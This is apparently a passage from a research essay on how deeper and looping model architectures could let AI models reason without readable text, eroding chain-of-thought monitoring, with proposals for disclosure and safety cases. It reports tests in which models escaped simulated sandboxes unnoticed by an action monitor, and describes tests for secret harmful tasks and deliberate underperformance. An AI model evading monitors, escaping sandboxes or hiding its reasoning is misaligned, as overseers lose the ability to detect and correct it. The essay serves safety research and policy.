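Depth has grown slowly because developers have had better uses for their compute, such as training larger models on more data, letting models write longer chains of thought, or adding experts instead of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion parameters per token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses all its parameters for each token.

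Sheffield and colleagues estimate the trend in three steps. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. The standard scaling laws recommend increasing that number as the square root of training compute, so depth should grow as the eighth root of compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, this gives

5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

or 22% more depth a year, which doubles it in about three and a half years.

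A change of design can increase depth much faster than that trend. GLM-5.4's loop added 36% to the number of layers run per token, equivalent to about a year and a half of the trend. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, which would be equivalent to three and a half to five and a half years. A model that took a thousand latent steps would multiply its opaque depth by a thousand, an increase that would take about 35 years at the trend's rate.

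Looping hasn't yet pushed models past the depth bound. If GLM-5.4's hidden state has between 4,097 and 16,384 numbers, Redwood Research's approximation for standard transformers puts its depth at between 9,400 and 9,900 gates with a context of a million tokens. Several models that don't loop are deeper. But at least two companies now sell or give away models that can run part of their network repeatedly, so the past trend is a poor guide to how fast depth could rise.

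Whether developers keep their models shallow depends on what they would give up by doing so. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the think tank IAPS, calls this loss the "monitorability tax". It describes a coordination problem in which every developer might be better off if all kept their models readable, but each fears falling behind if it does so alone. For now the tax seems small. Public comparisons at equal compute favor two loops at most, and the full-bandwidth transformer gained only a few points from switching on its feedback. The tax could rise if reinforcement learning, which suits feedback better than pretraining does, takes up more of the training budget.

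### What forecasters expected

In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a leading AI company adopts "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027. Its models then pass rich internal vectors from one step of their reasoning to the next, and people can no longer follow their thoughts directly. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer has announced such a model. Looping has already arrived, but it is a much milder change.

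In the post on Astra, Arike wonders whether reinforcement learning now takes a large enough share of compute to make recurrence worthwhile, as Arike predicted in 2025. The timing fits that prediction, but Arike's reasoning supports feedback between tokens, and the companies adopted loops instead. Memory savings or a shortage of good training text explain the choice of loops at least as well.

Roger also set up a prediction market, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, on the question with the limit of 100,000 operations. One copy of the market shows the chance at 47%, but so few people took part that the figure is weak evidence.

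*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report published in May, makes a broader forecast. The institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, who disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become dominant. But the report identifies more than twenty ways people could lose oversight of AI systems, and the institute concludes that today's oversight methods depend on properties that may not last, such as models reasoning in readable text. It expects that oversight will probably get worse unless someone intervenes, and considers methods for examining a model's internal states too immature to make up for the loss.

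The tests that Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in December were consistent with this. One experiment shows how much oversight might remain if the chain of thought became useless. The researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

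The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This gives some support to the idea that ambitious misbehavior is easier to detect, though here the evidence was in the model's actions rather than its writing. These forecasts also cover more than depth, since the models became harder to monitor in several ways at once. A company could keep its architecture fixed and still see most of this decline in monitorability.

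### What could hold depth down

No public rule limits how deep a model may be, and OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth set no limit for later models. OpenAI has a reason to keep depth low. Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, its arguments that particular models are safe enough to train or use. OpenAI also said it would deploy Astra with additional monitoring of the chain of thought. But Arike quotes an OpenAI job advertisement that mentions "preparing for potential losses" of such monitoring. If OpenAI is planning for that loss, it may not be willing to give up much performance to prevent it.

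Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report opaque serial depth regularly, not to cap it. The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Internal prototypes would be included because a design is easier to abandon before a company has built its products around it. Companies could give depth as a multiple of some open model's depth. Outside evaluators could interview employees instead of examining the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false statements.

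The proposal covers more than depth, which makes up for some of the gaps in the measure. Companies would share evidence about how well monitors work on their models, with outside reviews about every six months. In one suggested test, evaluators give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then check whether it can complete the harmful one without a monitor detecting it. They would then repeat the test after training the model to hide its reasoning, in case it had deliberately done badly the first time. Each company would also publish its policy on trading monitorability for performance and say roughly how much research compute goes into deeper architectures.

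A company could follow all of this and still build a model ten million gates deep. But disclosure would let others see the change and respond, which they currently can't do with closed models. It would also reduce the fear that competitors are secretly moving ahead, one of the pressures IAPS describes.

Companies so far disclose much less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers' own design choices could easily take away their ability to monitor a model's reasoning, and recommended that they publish standard tests of it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how often monitors detect bad behavior, and how much reading the reasoning helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind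 found that none of them covered all four. None of the indicators measures depth, so even full disclosure wouldn't reveal a change of architecture until it affected the results.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's architecture and number of parameters, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. The description of the architecture would presumably include a loop. But the Act doesn't define a measure of depth, and the documents aren't public. The duty also applies to models on the EU market, whereas Redwood Research wants reports on internal prototypes too. In *Suspicious Minds* (Lawfare, 2026), Christoph Winter argues more broadly that companies shouldn't gain capabilities at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize their systems.

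A binding commitment would have to specify what it protects. A limit on depth is fairly easy to check, but allows garbled reasoning. A minimum score on monitoring tests addresses garbled reasoning, but companies might tune their models to the tests. In the discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant suggests combining a commitment on architecture with one on monitorability, and replacing the minimum score with a duty to publish results. This seems the best option, since each part makes up for a weakness of the other. Korbak and colleagues caution that a promise to preserve the chain of thought exactly as it is could rule out training on the reasoning itself, even though such training might make models safer.

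### What a measured bound can support

A depth bound can still be useful in a safety case for one model over a limited period. GLM-5.4 is a good candidate because the way it shares its cache keeps the depth bounded. Once Z.ai releases the weights, outsiders could confirm that no result gets back to an early layer except through a token. They could then test which dangerous tasks the model can do without writing anything, and how often a monitor catches it doing the ones that require writing. With the bound confirmed, the model couldn't extend its unwritten reasoning just by producing more text. Without the bound, a test on short answers would be weak evidence of what the model could do over a long one.

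Such a case would need to state clearly when it expires. Developers would need a new one if they added more loops, changed how the cache is shared or introduced a memory made of hidden states. They would also need a new one for a new model of the same depth, because ability can rise much faster than depth. Between the earlier models and Astra, the UK AI Security Institute's measure of unwritten mathematics rose more than sixfold, while Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth could have increased by a factor of two or three.

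The bound can't support a general claim that advanced AI systems will be unable to plan in secret. Such a claim would have to cover models nobody has built yet, and a developer can remove the bound with a single design choice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a model can read hidden states from a lasting memory, process them and write the results back, its layers, width and text length no longer limit its opaque depth.

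*The Temporal Residual* showed that developers can add hidden-state feedback to a finished model, and anyone with the weights of an open model could try the same. A safety case based on the original model's depth would not cover the modified one, even if their text is equally readable.
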